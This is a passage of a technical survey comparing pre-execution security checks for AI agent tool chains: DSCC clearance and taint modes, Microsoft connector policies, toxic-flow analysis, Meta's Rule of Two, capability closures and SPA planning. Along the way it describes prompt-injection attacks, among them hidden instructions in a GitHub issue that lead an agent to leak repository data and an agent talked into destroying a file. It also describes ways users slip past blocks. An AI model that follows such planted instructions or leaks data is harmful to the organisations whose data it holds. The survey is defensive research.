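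The harm from exposure that really stays inside depends on who can see the result. A recent Microsoft fault is a useful comparison, although it involved one assistant and no tool chain. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential despite rules meant to prevent it. Clearance mode exists to prevent this kind of breach, in which an assistant handles data that policy has placed off limits. But according to a company statement in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, users had written the emails themselves, the emails were in their own draft and sent folders, and nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see.

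A planning tool that shows its list only to the user who ran the query is a similar case, but a tool that shares the list with a whole department is not. DSCC's four classes don't distinguish between these tools because they record how sensitive the data is, not who may read it. Labels can record who may read the data. In an example from Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, a response based on an email is labelled with the names of the people who may learn the email's contents. If a colleague named Marco was copied on the email, the label includes him, and the agent may send him the response without asking anyone. A system with such labels could allow the harmless planning tool and block the other.

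### Whether a session's controls reach the planning tool

One possible defence of taint mode is that when Database Query and Planning share a session, the merged policy applies the stricter controls to the whole session. These include AC-6 (least privilege), which the planning policy never declared. If AC-6 really governs the planning tool, the tool arguably has the protection that Confidential data requires and needs no separate review.

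In NIST's terms, a system can inherit a control, meaning that it is protected by something another party builds and runs. Access controls, logging and boundary protection can all be inherited. If the agent's software starts the planning tool as a process with no network access and permission to write to only one folder, those limits hold however badly the tool is written. The agent's software can also log every call to the tool.

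But an inherited control has to work in the actual system, and DSCC only computes that it applies. NIST warns that a matching control identifier doesn't show that an inherited control deals with the risk, and that organisations must examine the values they have filled in for it. DSCC's merged policy has no such values, only a level for each control. In this session, AC-6, the least-privilege control, is set to RESTRICT, so DSCC audits what the planning tool does, whereas least privilege would limit what the tool receives. A sandbox can't determine whether the planner needs the salary rows or only a to-do item such as "analyse the salary table". If the planning tool is an MCP server that another team runs on its own machine, the agent's software can't impose the sandbox at all.

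Storage is harder still. The Air-gapped Lab policy is Restricted, declares SC-28 (protection of stored information) and limits sessions to two hours. Taint mode allows the lab to be combined with the planning tool, and the merged policy includes both SC-28 and the two-hour limit. But if the agent is Claude Code, anything that passes through a tool is saved to an unencrypted transcript on disk, protected only by the operating system's file permissions, according to Anthropic's documentation. By default, the transcript stays there for 30 days, so a readable copy of the lab's data remains long after the session token expires. An administrator can shorten this period or turn transcripts off, but has to know to do it.

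Clearance mode would not have prevented this either. The agent's own software writes the transcript, and no policy in the catalogue covers that software, so the data would be on disk even if every tool in the session were Restricted. Clearance mode does require somebody to decide that the planning tool may receive the data, but whether that person asks about storage depends on the review. Taint mode requires no such decision, so an organisation that uses it should find out separately which controls its agent software enforces on every tool, and treat any other controls as unmet.

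### How far the figures depend on the catalogue

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the clearance-mode rates reflect how this catalogue spreads its policies across the classes and are not a property of the algorithm. A few alternative catalogues, each with 16 policies, show how much the rates depend on that spread. In all of them, the outbound policies keep SC-7 at DENY.

| Catalogue | Clearance: pairs blocked | Clearance: triples blocked | Taint: pairs blocked | Taint: triples blocked |
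|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 79.2% | 95.5% | 42.5% | 60.5% |
| Four policies per class, all four Public ones outbound | 80.0% | 97.1% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Four policies per class, only two Public ones outbound | 80.0% | 97.1% | 20.0% | 34.3% |
| As published, but with the four non-email Internal policies raised to Confidential | 59.2% | 78.4% | 42.5% | 60.5% |
| As published, but with all 12 non-outbound policies raised to Restricted | 42.5% | 60.5% | 42.5% | 60.5% |

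With four policies in each class, clearance mode allows 4 × 6 = 24 pairs and 4 × 4 = 16 triples, close to the published result. Taint mode allows 66 + 6 = 72 pairs if all four Public policies are outbound. If two of them are internal-only (a calculator and a unit converter, say), it blocks only the 2 × 12 = 24 pairs that join an outbound policy to one above Public. This halves taint mode's block rate and leaves clearance mode's unchanged. The block rate depends on how evenly the policies are spread over the classes in clearance mode, and on how many of them can send data out in taint mode.

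The last row of the table shows that clearance mode allows exactly the same combinations as taint mode if an organisation approves every internal tool for the most sensitive class. The organisation could make those approvals by editing 10 entries in a file, without reviewing anything. The block rate would look just as good as it would with reviews, but the check would protect no better than taint mode does.

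Real catalogues also change quickly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public MCP tools and estimated their use from download counts. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, so building a catalogue mostly around a coding agent is reasonable. But between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use going to "action" tools, which change something outside the model, rose from 27% to 65%. Stein attributes this to general-purpose tools, such as those for operating a browser or a whole computer.

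Action tools and outbound tools are different categories, since editing a local file is an action that sends nothing out, and a web search sends out a query without being an action. General-purpose tools are the main difficulty for DSCC. A browser logged in to a company's systems can read Confidential pages and post to any website. An accurate policy would label it Confidential and outbound, and the boundary rule would then reject it in both modes, even on its own. Its owner could split it into an internal browser and a public one, or understate in the policy what it does.

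### Combinations, tasks and attacks

The enumeration gives every combination equal weight. Deleting a scheduled job while connected to the VPN counts as one pair, and so does reading a file and then running a shell command, which a coding agent may do hundreds of times a day. A mode that blocked only the second pair would have a very low block rate but be useless for programming. To learn how much either mode hinders agents, someone would have to give them real tasks and count how many they finish.

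*ToolGuardian*, the rule-based checker mentioned in the previous section, came closer to this kind of test by scoring both the detection of malicious tools and the preservation of legitimate uses. It found that richer static evidence about the tools sometimes made the checker's decisions worse, because the evidence revealed powerful but legitimate abilities and led the checker to restrict or reject harmless tools. DSCC's enumeration would count such a mistake as one more blocked combination.

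A high block rate also doesn't mean that a system stops many attacks, because the enumeration involves no attacker and no model. In the ChainFuzzer example from the opening section, an agent runs a downloaded file. Both modes would refuse that set of tools, but the rule that blocks it is meant to stop leaks and would apply even if the file were safe. In the STAC example from the same section, an attacker talks an agent into destroying the only copy of a document, which the agent can do with a shell alone. DSCC accepts a session containing only the shell in either mode, and destroying the document moves no data across a boundary.

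## What it takes to approve each tool for each data class

Clearance mode blocks 44 pairs that taint mode allows, because nobody has approved one of the two tools for the other's data. A reviewer can unblock a pair by credentialing the lower-level tool, which means finding it fit for the higher class of data and raising its level. But in DSCC, a tool's single level is both its clearance and what it adds to the session's high-water mark, so raising the level to unblock one pair can block the tool's use with other, lower-level tools.

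### One level per tool

The planning tool is an example of the difficulty. At its published level of Internal, clearance mode lets it work with three other policies. If a reviewer raises it to Confidential, it can work with the six Confidential policies but no longer with the Internal ones. At Restricted, it can work only with the shell and the air-gapped lab, even though a to-do list contains no Restricted data of its own.

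Schneider and colleagues write that a deployment will have few blocks if its tools are set at appropriate levels. But no single level is appropriate for a tool that processes whatever it receives.

One way round this is to register the tool once for each class. Schneider and colleagues don't calculate how many registrations that would take, but the number can be worked out from their catalogue. It has 12 policies that keep data inside the organisation: four Internal, six Confidential and two Restricted. Offering all 12 at all three classes takes 12 × 3 = 36 registrations, 24 more than the catalogue has now. Of the new registrations, 14 are above the tool's published level, so someone has to review whether the tool is fit for more sensitive data. The other 10 are below it and need engineering work. For example, an Internal version of Database Query is correctly labelled only if it runs under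 an account that cannot open Confidential tables.

Even then, a chain cannot mix data classes. In a Confidential session, the agent must use the Confidential copy of every tool. If it starts with the Internal copies and then needs a Confidential file, it has to start again. Any two of the 12 policies could now work together in some session, but clearance mode would still block 432 of the 630 pairs formed by the 36 registrations (68.6%).

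### Two levels per tool

A design with two levels avoids the duplication. Each tool has an input ceiling, Kᵢ, which is the most sensitive class it may receive, and an output level, Oᵢ, which is the most sensitive class of new data it brings in. The check becomes:

H = max(C₀, O₁, …, Oₙ)

Reject the chain if any Kᵢ < H.

H is the high-water mark, and DSCC's clearance check is the special case in which Kᵢ = Oᵢ for every tool. A low output level does not lower H. For example, if the planning tool receives salary data, Database Query has already raised H to Confidential, and H stays at that level.

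In *APPA* (2026), a tool's contract specifies the label its result will contribute separately from the conditions that the labels must meet before the tool may run. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) likewise checks a tool's input against a policy that the deployer sets for that tool.

The same catalogue shows how much work two levels would take. Suppose that every output level stays as published, every ceiling starts at the same level, and the organisation then raises ceilings in stages:

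| Stage | Reviews added | Internal pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings as published | 0 | 22 |
| Four Internal policies raised to Confidential | 4 | 46 |
| Six Confidential policies raised to Restricted | 6 | 58 |
| The four Internal policies raised again, to Restricted | 4 | 66 |

If the organisation raises all ten ceilings straight to Restricted, it needs 10 reviews instead of 14. It can then combine any two of the 12 internal policies, the same 66 pairs as in taint mode. Sessions also keep accurate labels, with 6 of the pairs counting as Internal, 39 as Confidential and 21 as Restricted. Raising the ten single levels instead, as in the previous section's last alternative catalogue, would make every pair count as Restricted. The planning tool could then never share a session with an email tool, even after the organisation repaired the email policy.

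Ten reviews may be too few, because the ten policies cover 24 tools, and two tools with the same documented security needs can still store their input in different places.

Both designs can allow the same chains, but taint mode avoids the work of reviewing the tools. Without those reviews, nobody learns where a tool stores the data it receives or who can read it there. Some tools would presumably fail a review and keep their lower ceilings. Taint mode admits these tools too, without showing which ones would have failed.

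### Who writes the policies and keeps them current

Schneider and colleagues divide the work between a central security team and the developers of each tool. The central team owns the classification scheme, the list of controls and the minimum levels. The developers write the policy for their own tool because they know best what data it handles. But they also have an incentive to write the most permissive policy that lets the tool run smoothly, which is why Schneider and colleagues want central minimums and an audit.

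With one level per tool, however, a policy can be too permissive if the level is set too low or too high. Developers can benefit from either error, because a salary database marked Public may share a session with an outbound tool, and a planning tool whose level is too high can join Confidential sessions. A minimum level prevents only levels that are too low. With separate input and output levels for each tool, the central team could set a minimum for the output level and refuse to raise the input ceiling without a review.

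When DSCC rejects a chain, it reports which setting caused the rejection, so an investigation can start with one tool. The developer whose chain failed wants that setting changed but often can't change it, because only the owner of the blocking policy may relax it.

Policies also go out of date. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how permissions accumulate because new features bring requests for more access and nobody withdraws that access when a feature is removed. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an assessment of MCP servers on the public internet, mentions the "rug-pull" attack, in which a server changes what a tool does after the user has approved it.

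A tool's code also changes when its developers fix vulnerabilities. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. The average repair came 37 days after disclosure and changed about 204 lines of code. Four of the 41 repairs they assessed left the vulnerability exploitable. A review done before such a repair covers different code, so an approval should apply to one version of a tool and lapse when the code changes.

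*ToolFence* (2026) deals with part of this by keeping two lists. The agent sees a catalogue that may contain third-party descriptions, while the software that checks its calls uses a fixed list of reviewed tools, parameters and effects, so a supplier cannot change the check by rewriting a description. But the fixed list does not show when the code behind an unchanged interface has changed, and if another company runs the server, the organisation has no code to compare.

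### Whether a wrong block is cheap to undo

With this much upkeep, some policies will always be wrong or late, and in clearance mode many of those errors will block legitimate work. Schneider and colleagues accept this, arguing that wrong blocks are a nuisance but people can see them and amend the policy, whereas nobody can undo a leak.

The argument depends on blocked users waiting for the amendment. Some will instead paste the text into an outside chatbot, where DSCC has no labels and keeps no log. The wrong block then causes a leak as permanent as any other. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) cites a 2023 leak of Samsung data through a cloud AI service, which shows that data can leak this way, but not that a block led anyone to use the service.

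A user can also bypass DSCC within the system by copying data between sessions. After one session reads the file, the user can copy its answer into a request to a new session that has an outbound tool. The new session starts at Public by default, even though the request contains the copied answer.

For the file-reader breach, the argument still holds. The block prevents an outside leak, so if a user gets round it, the organisation is hardly worse off than with no check at all. It is weaker for the 44 pairs that only clearance mode blocks, because none of them includes an outbound tool. If the policies describe the tools correctly, allowing such a pair exposes data only to an unreviewed tool inside the organisation. Blocking it may lead some fraction p of users to take the data outside, and the block does more harm than good if

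p × (harm of an outside leak) > harm of the internal exposure

If an outside leak is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 5% of blocked users. Nobody knows p for DSCC, because the evaluation involved no users. The value of p probably depends on how long people wait for a correction. The recoverability argument is therefore a good reason to keep the boundary rule, but a much less certain one for keeping the clearance check.

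### How much usable metadata exists

Reviews would go faster if tools came with the information that a reviewer needs. Mostly they don't. Shi and colleagues ranked MCP projects on GitHub by popularity, screened them by hand and collected the metadata of 1,856 tools from 100 servers. Every tool had a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. Only 325 tools (17.5%) used annotations, MCP's optional yes-or-no hints, and 234 (12.6%) had a schema for their output. The researchers also graded the descriptions:

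| Most detailed content | Tool descriptions | Parameter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 0.05% | 9.70% |
| Basic function | 65.19% | 11.26% |
| Operating constraints | 27.75% | 77.21% |
| Security guidance | 7.00% | 1.83% |

A description reached the top grade if it mentioned security restrictions, ways to prevent misuse or limits on access. None of these identifies a data class, so a reviewer would still have to check even the 130 tools in the top grade. The sample also favours popular projects, and obscure ones may well be worse.

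Another experiment by Shi and colleagues shows why good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that metadata is accurate. They added warnings to tool descriptions and measured how often malicious requests still succeeded against GPT-4o. The success rate was 56.6% with no warning, 21.6% with a general warning, 6.7% with a warning about the weakness their system had identified, and 9.9% with a warning about the wrong weakness. Specific warnings apparently make the model more careful even when they are inaccurate.

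Auditors can examine the tool itself instead. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a scanner that searches Python code and metadata for risky operations. The scanner can also run a server in an isolated container and record what it does. It flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) in a benchmark of attacks through tool descriptions. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the code search caught both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, while running the servers caught all nine.

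That last result is weaker than it looks. Five of the JavaScript servers got the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their faults ranged from outdated packages to a deceptive name. The scanner was probably reacting to something that all five do. Because the set contains no safe servers, it also can't show how many harmless tools the scanner would flag.

*My Credentials, Please* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a tool can read files it doesn't need, which is easier to answer firmly. Its system, MCP-FSD, infers the smallest file access each tool needs, then runs the tool and checks the response for the contents of planted files. If the contents of an out-of-bounds file come back, the reviewer knows that the tool's output level must account for files outside its intended folder.

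### Deriving a policy from the code

*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the approval work. It cites earlier studies that found an MCP tool's description and code disagree in 10% to 13% of cases, so it works from the code. In its running example, one tool fetches news and keeps its access token in a shared store. Another tool sends the user's preferences to a server by sending the entire store, including the token, and neither tool's description mentions this.

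ACaM analyses an agent in several steps:

1. It maps the agent's tools and the channels between them, such as files, network calls and shared memory. Each channel gets a starting label of Public, Internal or Secret.
2. Conventional program analysis follows data through the code and records what each tool does with it.
3. A language model answers the questions that this analysis can't settle, for instance whether a condition in the code checks the user's privileges. It cannot overrule anything that the analysis has established.
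4. ACaM carries the results from tool to tool until nothing changes.

The result describes each tool by 19 standard properties, such as whether it reads secrets or communicates externally, plus others specific to the agent.

Santra and colleagues tested ACaM on 24 agents they had annotated by hand. It scored 98.3% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false capabilities. Program analysis alone scored 93.4%, and language models alone scored 81.4%, even with the best of 12 set-ups chosen for each agent. The average analysis cost about $0.77 and took 57 seconds. But 14 of the 24 agents are variants of the other 10 with hidden leaks the researchers added, so the test covered only 10 independent programs.

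ACaM could fill in parts of a DSCC policy with very little effort, because whether a tool can send data out depends largely on its code. ACaM would at least show that a shell tool can start other programs, which should make a reviewer doubt the catalogue's "internal-only" entry for the Bash Executor.

The output level is harder to derive. When a program builds a file path as it runs, ACaM can't determine which file it will open and labels the read Internal by default. A general-purpose file reader works this way, so a Restricted memo could be labelled Internal. The input ceiling depends on the organisation's rules and on where the tool runs, so it can't be derived from the code. ACaM also needs Python source code, so it can't examine a remote server that someone else operates. Santra and colleagues suggest generating least-privilege policies from ACaM's results but leave that for future work.

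An organisation can start before finishing all this, though. *APPA* accepts tools that aren't fully labelled, and any check that passes with partial labels would also pass with complete ones. The missing labels presumably cause some extra blocking until somebody supplies them.

### Clearance in enclawed and SEAgent

enclawed and SEAgent are two existing systems that take nearly opposite approaches to approval. enclawed is a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects language models to chat services and other software. Each add-on module has a manifest that declares one clearance, and somebody must sign it. The organisation keeps a list of trusted signers and of the clearances that each may grant. When the assistant starts, enclawed checks that the signature is genuine and that the signer may grant the declared clearance. This closes a gap in DSCC's central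 minimums, because a developer can't claim a Restricted clearance without a signature from somebody entitled to grant it.

The strict version of enclawed rejects unsigned modules, and the open version loads them with a warning. Of about 130 modules, 28 have signed manifests, including those that run language models locally. Metere deliberately left 96 unsigned, mainly connections to cloud services. Manifests also record how thoroughly somebody has checked the module, as "unverified", "declared", "tested" or "formal". In the strict version, a module that needs network access must be at least "tested" and must list the hosts it will contact.

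The example manifest that Metere gives contains no fingerprint of the module's code, so its signature proves who vouched for the module but not that the code has stayed the same since. enclawed also shares DSCC's difficulty with single levels. Because Metere adopts the "no write down" rule, a module running at Restricted couldn't update an Internal file. Military systems traditionally get round this by letting a cleared user log in at a lower level.

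*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which gives each tool five fixed labels instead of a clearance. Three labels record whether the tool acts locally, externally or on physical devices; whether it reads, writes or executes; and how much harm it could do. The other two record whether its output contains personal data and whether that output is trusted or unfiltered. A language model proposes the labels and people correct them.

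Most of SEAgent's rules refer to these labels rather than to particular tools. For example, one rule blocks any path from unfiltered external content to a tool that can change or execute something with moderate or serious consequences. With four such rules, SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks, which had 80 and 74 tools. Whoever adds a tool has to assign it five labels but doesn't have to decide which data classes it may receive, which is far less work than a review.

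The drawback is that the rules can miss tools. None of the labels records what a tool may receive, so a rule against the planning-tool breach would probably have to name the planning tool. SEAgent also allows anything that no rule forbids. Its rule against stealing personal data names only the tool that sends email, so an organisation that adds a Slack tool must remember to add it to the rule.

Fixed labels can also block harmless work. In a test on ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Wikipedia was labelled "unfiltered", and Ji and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could label it "trusted". That would prevent the two false alarms, but anybody can edit Wikipedia, so SEAgent would no longer guard against instructions planted there.

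An organisation can also set a SEAgent rule to ask the user instead of blocking. If the user chooses to always allow the same pattern, SEAgent writes a permanent exception that overrides its general rules. A user in a hurry can make this decision with one click, whereas enclawed's strict version requires an approved signer to make the equivalent decision.

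## Other advance checks: connector groups, flow graphs and capability sets

DSCC needs a six-part policy for every tool. Other advance checks need less information, and Microsoft already offers one in Power Platform, its products for building apps, automated workflows and agents with little or no code. Copilot Studio is the product for agents.

### Connector groups

A connector in Power Platform is a packaged link to a service, such as the document store SharePoint or the customer database Salesforce. An administrator can write a data policy that sorts connectors into three groups. According to Microsoft's *Manage data policies*, Business is for connectors that handle sensitive data, Non-business is for the rest, and Blocked is for connectors that nobody may use. Business and Non-business connectors can't share data, so no single app, workflow or agent may combine them.

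Microsoft illustrates the danger with SharePoint data that is posted automatically to a company's Twitter feed. Its sample policy puts SharePoint and Salesforce in Business, puts Twitter and Facebook in Blocked, and leaves everything else, including the email service Outlook.com, in Non-business. An agent can then combine SharePoint with Salesforce but not with Outlook.com. The block alone prevents the Twitter leak, because no agent can use Twitter at all. A company that wants some agents to post on Twitter could move that connector to Non-business. Agents could then use either Twitter or SharePoint, but the ban on mixing groups would stop any one agent from using both.

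A set passes only if all its members belong to the same group, so the rule works like DSCC's clearance check with two classes instead of four. Checking pairs is enough, because if A shares a group with B, and B with C, then A shares it with C. This also holds when several policies cover the same environment (a workspace with its own apps, agents and rules). Microsoft applies the most restrictive policy to each combination, so two connectors must share a group under every policy.

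Two groups do nearly as much as taint mode in the 32-tool catalogue from Schneider and colleagues. Suppose an administrator puts the 26 tools that keep data inside the organisation in Business and the six outbound tools in Non-business. The rule then allows 340 of the 496 tool pairs (325 within Business and 15 within Non-business) and blocks the other 31.5%. Taint mode gives the same verdicts for chains of any length once the organisation has reclassified email as Public. DSCC also works out controls and a time limit for the session, but the yes-or-no decision needs only one entry per tool instead of six.

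Like taint mode, the groups allow the planning-tool breach, because Database Query and the planning tool would both be in Business. The groups also don't account for the direction of a flow. The policy forbids copying a public newsletter from Outlook.com into SharePoint, although Denning's rules would allow it. The policy also doesn't record whether a connector can send data out. If an administrator puts an email connector in Business so that agents can mail reports to customers, the agents can also email out any SharePoint document. DSCC's boundary rule would refuse that combination of connectors if the documents were Confidential.

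New connectors go into Non-business by default. This is safe for a new social network but not for a new payroll system, because agents can combine the payroll system with Outlook.com until somebody moves it.

Since early 2025, Microsoft has enforced data policies on every customer's Copilot Studio agents, including those it had previously exempted. A developer can't publish an agent that violates a policy, and blocking a connector also blocks any MCP tools that depend on it. Policy changes usually take full effect within an hour but can take 24 hours in extreme cases, according to Microsoft's *Data policies*. However, customers start with no policy, and the sample policy exempts test environments, where developers can combine any connectors. A test agent that signs in to the real SharePoint site can leak real documents.

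### Approving connectors one at a time

Microsoft has designed advanced connector policies (ACP) to replace the groups. Each environment gets a list of approved connectors and actions, and ACP blocks everything else, including connectors that Microsoft adds later. Microsoft's *Advanced connector policies (preview)* explains that ACP drops the Business and Non-business categories because Microsoft didn't consider them effective for managing policies.

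The current status of ACP is unclear. Microsoft opened a public preview in November 2024 and announced general availability in its June 2026 product update. The customer notice, which the IT company itelio republished, gives the date as 4 June, but it now begins with an update that Microsoft has disabled the feature and will announce a new date. Administrators should check whether ACP works in their own environments before planning around it.

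ACP covers only MCP connectors and certified connectors, which Microsoft has tested. It doesn't yet cover custom connectors or the HTTP connector. Microsoft doesn't plan to include "virtual" connectors, which are switches for features such as publishing an agent that anyone can use without logging in. Administrators can approve some actions of an ordinary connector and block others, but according to the preview documentation, they can only block an MCP server as a whole.

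Controlling single actions is better than approving a whole connector. Nakhaei (2026), in *ACP, Agents and the Move Toward Capability-Level Governance*, describes an app that needs only two of a connector's 30 operations: looking up a customer and listing that customer's orders. Approving the whole connector would also let the app delete records. Nakhaei argues that this matters more for agents, which choose their own tools as they run. Unfortunately, the finer control doesn't extend to the tools on an MCP server.

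ACP drops the old groups' rule on combinations. Suppose one agent needs SharePoint and another needs Outlook.com. The old groups make both connectors available but prevent any agent from using them together. An ACP list that contains both lets any agent in the environment combine them. If an organisation approved all 32 tools in the DSCC catalogue this way, it would permit all 496 pairs, including the 156 that join an internal tool to an outbound one.

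An organisation can get some of this protection back by putting the two agents in separate environments with different lists, or by approving Outlook.com for reading mail but not for sending it. It can also run ACP alongside the old data policies, and Power Platform then applies whichever setting is stricter.

Another mode, ACP-only, ignores the old policies. Taken literally, this means neither system covers the HTTP connector, the kind of tool that sends data out in the file-reader breach. Microsoft recommends this mode only for organisations that have moved all their connector rules to ACP, and tells everyone else to keep the old policies for custom and HTTP connectors.

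### Toxic flows and the Rule of Two

Connector groups keep sensitive data away from outside services whether or not anyone is attacking, while toxic flow analysis looks specifically for openings an attacker could use. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, designed it to find problems such as the "lethal trifecta". The programmer Simon Willison coined this term for an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out. Prompt injection can make such an agent leak private data, but the attack fails if any of these three capabilities is missing.

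Invariant Labs had demonstrated such an attack through the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker posted an issue, a kind of bug report, containing hidden instructions. An agent that read the issue then leaked sensitive data from a repository it could access.

The analysis has three steps:

1. Draw a graph of the agent's tools, with an arrow from one tool to another if the agent could call them in that order.
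2. Mark each tool for the trustworthiness of its content, the sensitivity of its data and whether it could send data out.
3. Find and score the paths that would lead to a security violation, such as one that joins an untrusted input, a sensitive read and an outward channel.

Invariant Labs argues that a proper check has to consider every possible combination of tools, which for 32 tools means about 4.3 billion sets. Checking for the trifecta is much simpler, because it only requires asking whether a set contains at least one tool of each of the three kinds. A model can usually call its tools in any order, so the graph has every possible arrow and any such set contains a dangerous path. Drawing the graph helps only if something rules out certain sequences, or if the analysis also uses records of what agents did, which the framework allows.

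Invariant Labs released an early preview in July 2025 as part of MCP-scan, a program that inspects the tools installed for applications such as Claude Desktop. It warns the user and leaves the decision to them. The announcement included no detection or false-alarm rates, and many ordinary set-ups would trigger a warning. An email account alone meets all three conditions, because strangers can write to it, it holds private messages, and it can send them on.

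Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, turns the same idea into a limit on a session. An agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. An email assistant could meet the rule by reading only messages from known senders, or by writing drafts for the user to send. The last property is broader than in the trifecta because it includes deleting a file or running a command.

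The Rule of Two is a defence against prompt injection, so it permits some sessions that DSCC would reject. An agent with access to a salary database and a send-only email tool has only two of the properties, but it could still email the wrong data by mistake. The table below applies the connector groups, an ACP list and the Rule of Two to four breaches from the opening section. For the groups, it assumes that the administrator has put internal tools in Business and outbound tools in Non-business. For the ACP list, it assumes that the administrator has approved every tool.

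| Breach | Connector groups | ACP list | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent posts an internal document through an HTTP client | Stopped | Allowed | Needs supervision, because the client also fetches untrusted pages |
| The agent gives Confidential query results to the planning tool | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent downloads a stranger's script and runs it | Stopped if the shell is in Business | Allowed | Needs supervision if the machine holds private data |
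| The user talks the agent into deleting the only copy of a document | Allowed | Allowed, unless the administrator has blocked deletion | Allowed if the user counts as trusted |

### Capability sets

The trifecta is dangerous only when all three of its elements are present, so a table of forbidden pairs can't express it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) provides a general notation for such cases. A capability is anything a system can do, such as querying a database. A rule (S, T) means that once a system has every capability in the set S, it also gains those in T. These rules form a directed hypergraph, which, unlike an ordinary graph, allows one arrow to start from several points.

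The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and to which the rules can add nothing. One can compute it by starting with A and repeatedly applying every rule whose preconditions are all present, until nothing changes. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, the agent starts with two capabilities: understanding the request and retrieving the user's profile. The first round adds flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The profile and the two searches then make price comparison possible, which leads to the bookings. After five rounds, the agent has all 12 capabilities in the example.

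For safety, an organisation names a set F of forbidden capabilities. A set A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F. Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets can be unsafe when joined, and the proof needs only three capabilities. Let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together produce f:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

If u₁ is reading internal documents, u₂ is posting to outside servers and f is disclosure, this is the file-reader breach.

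The theorem also shows that if every rule has a single precondition, then cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), so joining safe sets is always safe. Approving tools separately is therefore sound as long as no danger depends on two capabilities together. Spera writes that "pairwise" models cannot detect the failure, meaning graphs in which one capability leads to another. A table of forbidden tool pairs would still catch the counterexample. Such a table can miss a danger only if the rule behind it has at least three preconditions, as with the trifecta or the three tools that have no network zone in common.

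Computing a closure takes time proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules and k is the most preconditions any rule has. Spera also proves that detecting whether joint rules produce any new capability is P-complete, so a computer can do it in reasonable time, but splitting the work among many processors probably won't speed it up much.

Two of the other theorems are wrong. One concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one member is removed. Spera states that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method exists unless P = NP. But a program can recognise one quickly by computing the closure of the whole set, then computing it again with each member left out in turn, which takes 11 runs for a set of ten capabilities. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow because there may be very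 many. If a breach has ten stages and either of two tools can perform each stage, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal combinations of tools. A permission system doesn't need that list, because it can check whether the requested tools are safe with one closure run.

According to the other faulty theorem, capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that adding one to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. Spera's own counterexample contradicts this, because adding u₂ to the empty set gains one capability while adding it to {u₁} gains two. A guarantee about choosing new capabilities one at a time depends on this theorem, so it has no proof. Neither mistake affects the main theorem or the closure algorithm.

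Spera examined 900 multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). Most of these dependencies come from how tasks work, such as a price comparison that needs the results of two searches, so the figure doesn't mean that 42.6% of sessions are unsafe. For ToolBench, a program identified the dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of the records. Spera planned to repeat the measurement on two more benchmarks with independent labels but had no results yet.

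The main theorem adds very little mathematically. Spera calls the counterexample intentionally minimal and acknowledges that logicians already knew the effect and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. Accepting the file-reader example means accepting the theorem, which shows that some safe sets are unsafe when combined but doesn't identify which ones.

The notation is more useful, because it can express any advance check in which adding a tool never makes a rejected set acceptable. Each minimal rejected set becomes one rule. Rules for an ACP list have one precondition, an unapproved connector. Connector groups need two preconditions, the trifecta needs up to three, and DSCC's zone rule can need more. An organisation could therefore combine all these checks and run them in a single pass.

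Someone still has to write the rules, which is most of the work. If nobody has recorded that `ping` can send data out of the organisation, the closure of a file reader and a shell that can run `ping` will contain nothing forbidden.

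## Checking an ordered plan before it runs

The checks described so far cover a set of tools but not the order in which they run, so they have to assume the worst order. Suppose an agent must convert a salary budget into euros. It fetches today's exchange rate from a public website, opens the salary file, works out the total and shows it to the user. Nothing leaves the organisation after the agent opens the file. But the task needs an HTTP client and a file reader, and DSCC rejects that pair in both modes.

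A checker that has the steps in order can accept this task. If it also has a record of which values each step uses, it can accept more tasks. For example, the agent could post a notice to the website after opening the salary file, as long as the wording was fixed before the file was opened. With an ordinary agent, there is no guarantee that the notice is independent of the file, because the opened file is in the model's context and could influence anything the model writes afterwards.

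### How SPA plans and checks

SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, calls the planning model once per request to get a complete plan before any tool runs. The planner receives the user's request, the tool catalogue and short descriptions of stored results, but never a tool's output. If the plan is malformed or fails the flow check, SPA drops the request. Otherwise, a simple interpreter carries out the steps exactly as written.

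The planner writes in a restricted language with six kinds of step:

- `retrieve` loads a result stored during an earlier request.
- `tool` calls a tool, and is the only step that can change anything outside SPA.
- `q-llm` gives text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
- `display` shows something to the user.
- `condition` chooses between two branches.
- `loop` repeats some steps for each item in a collection.

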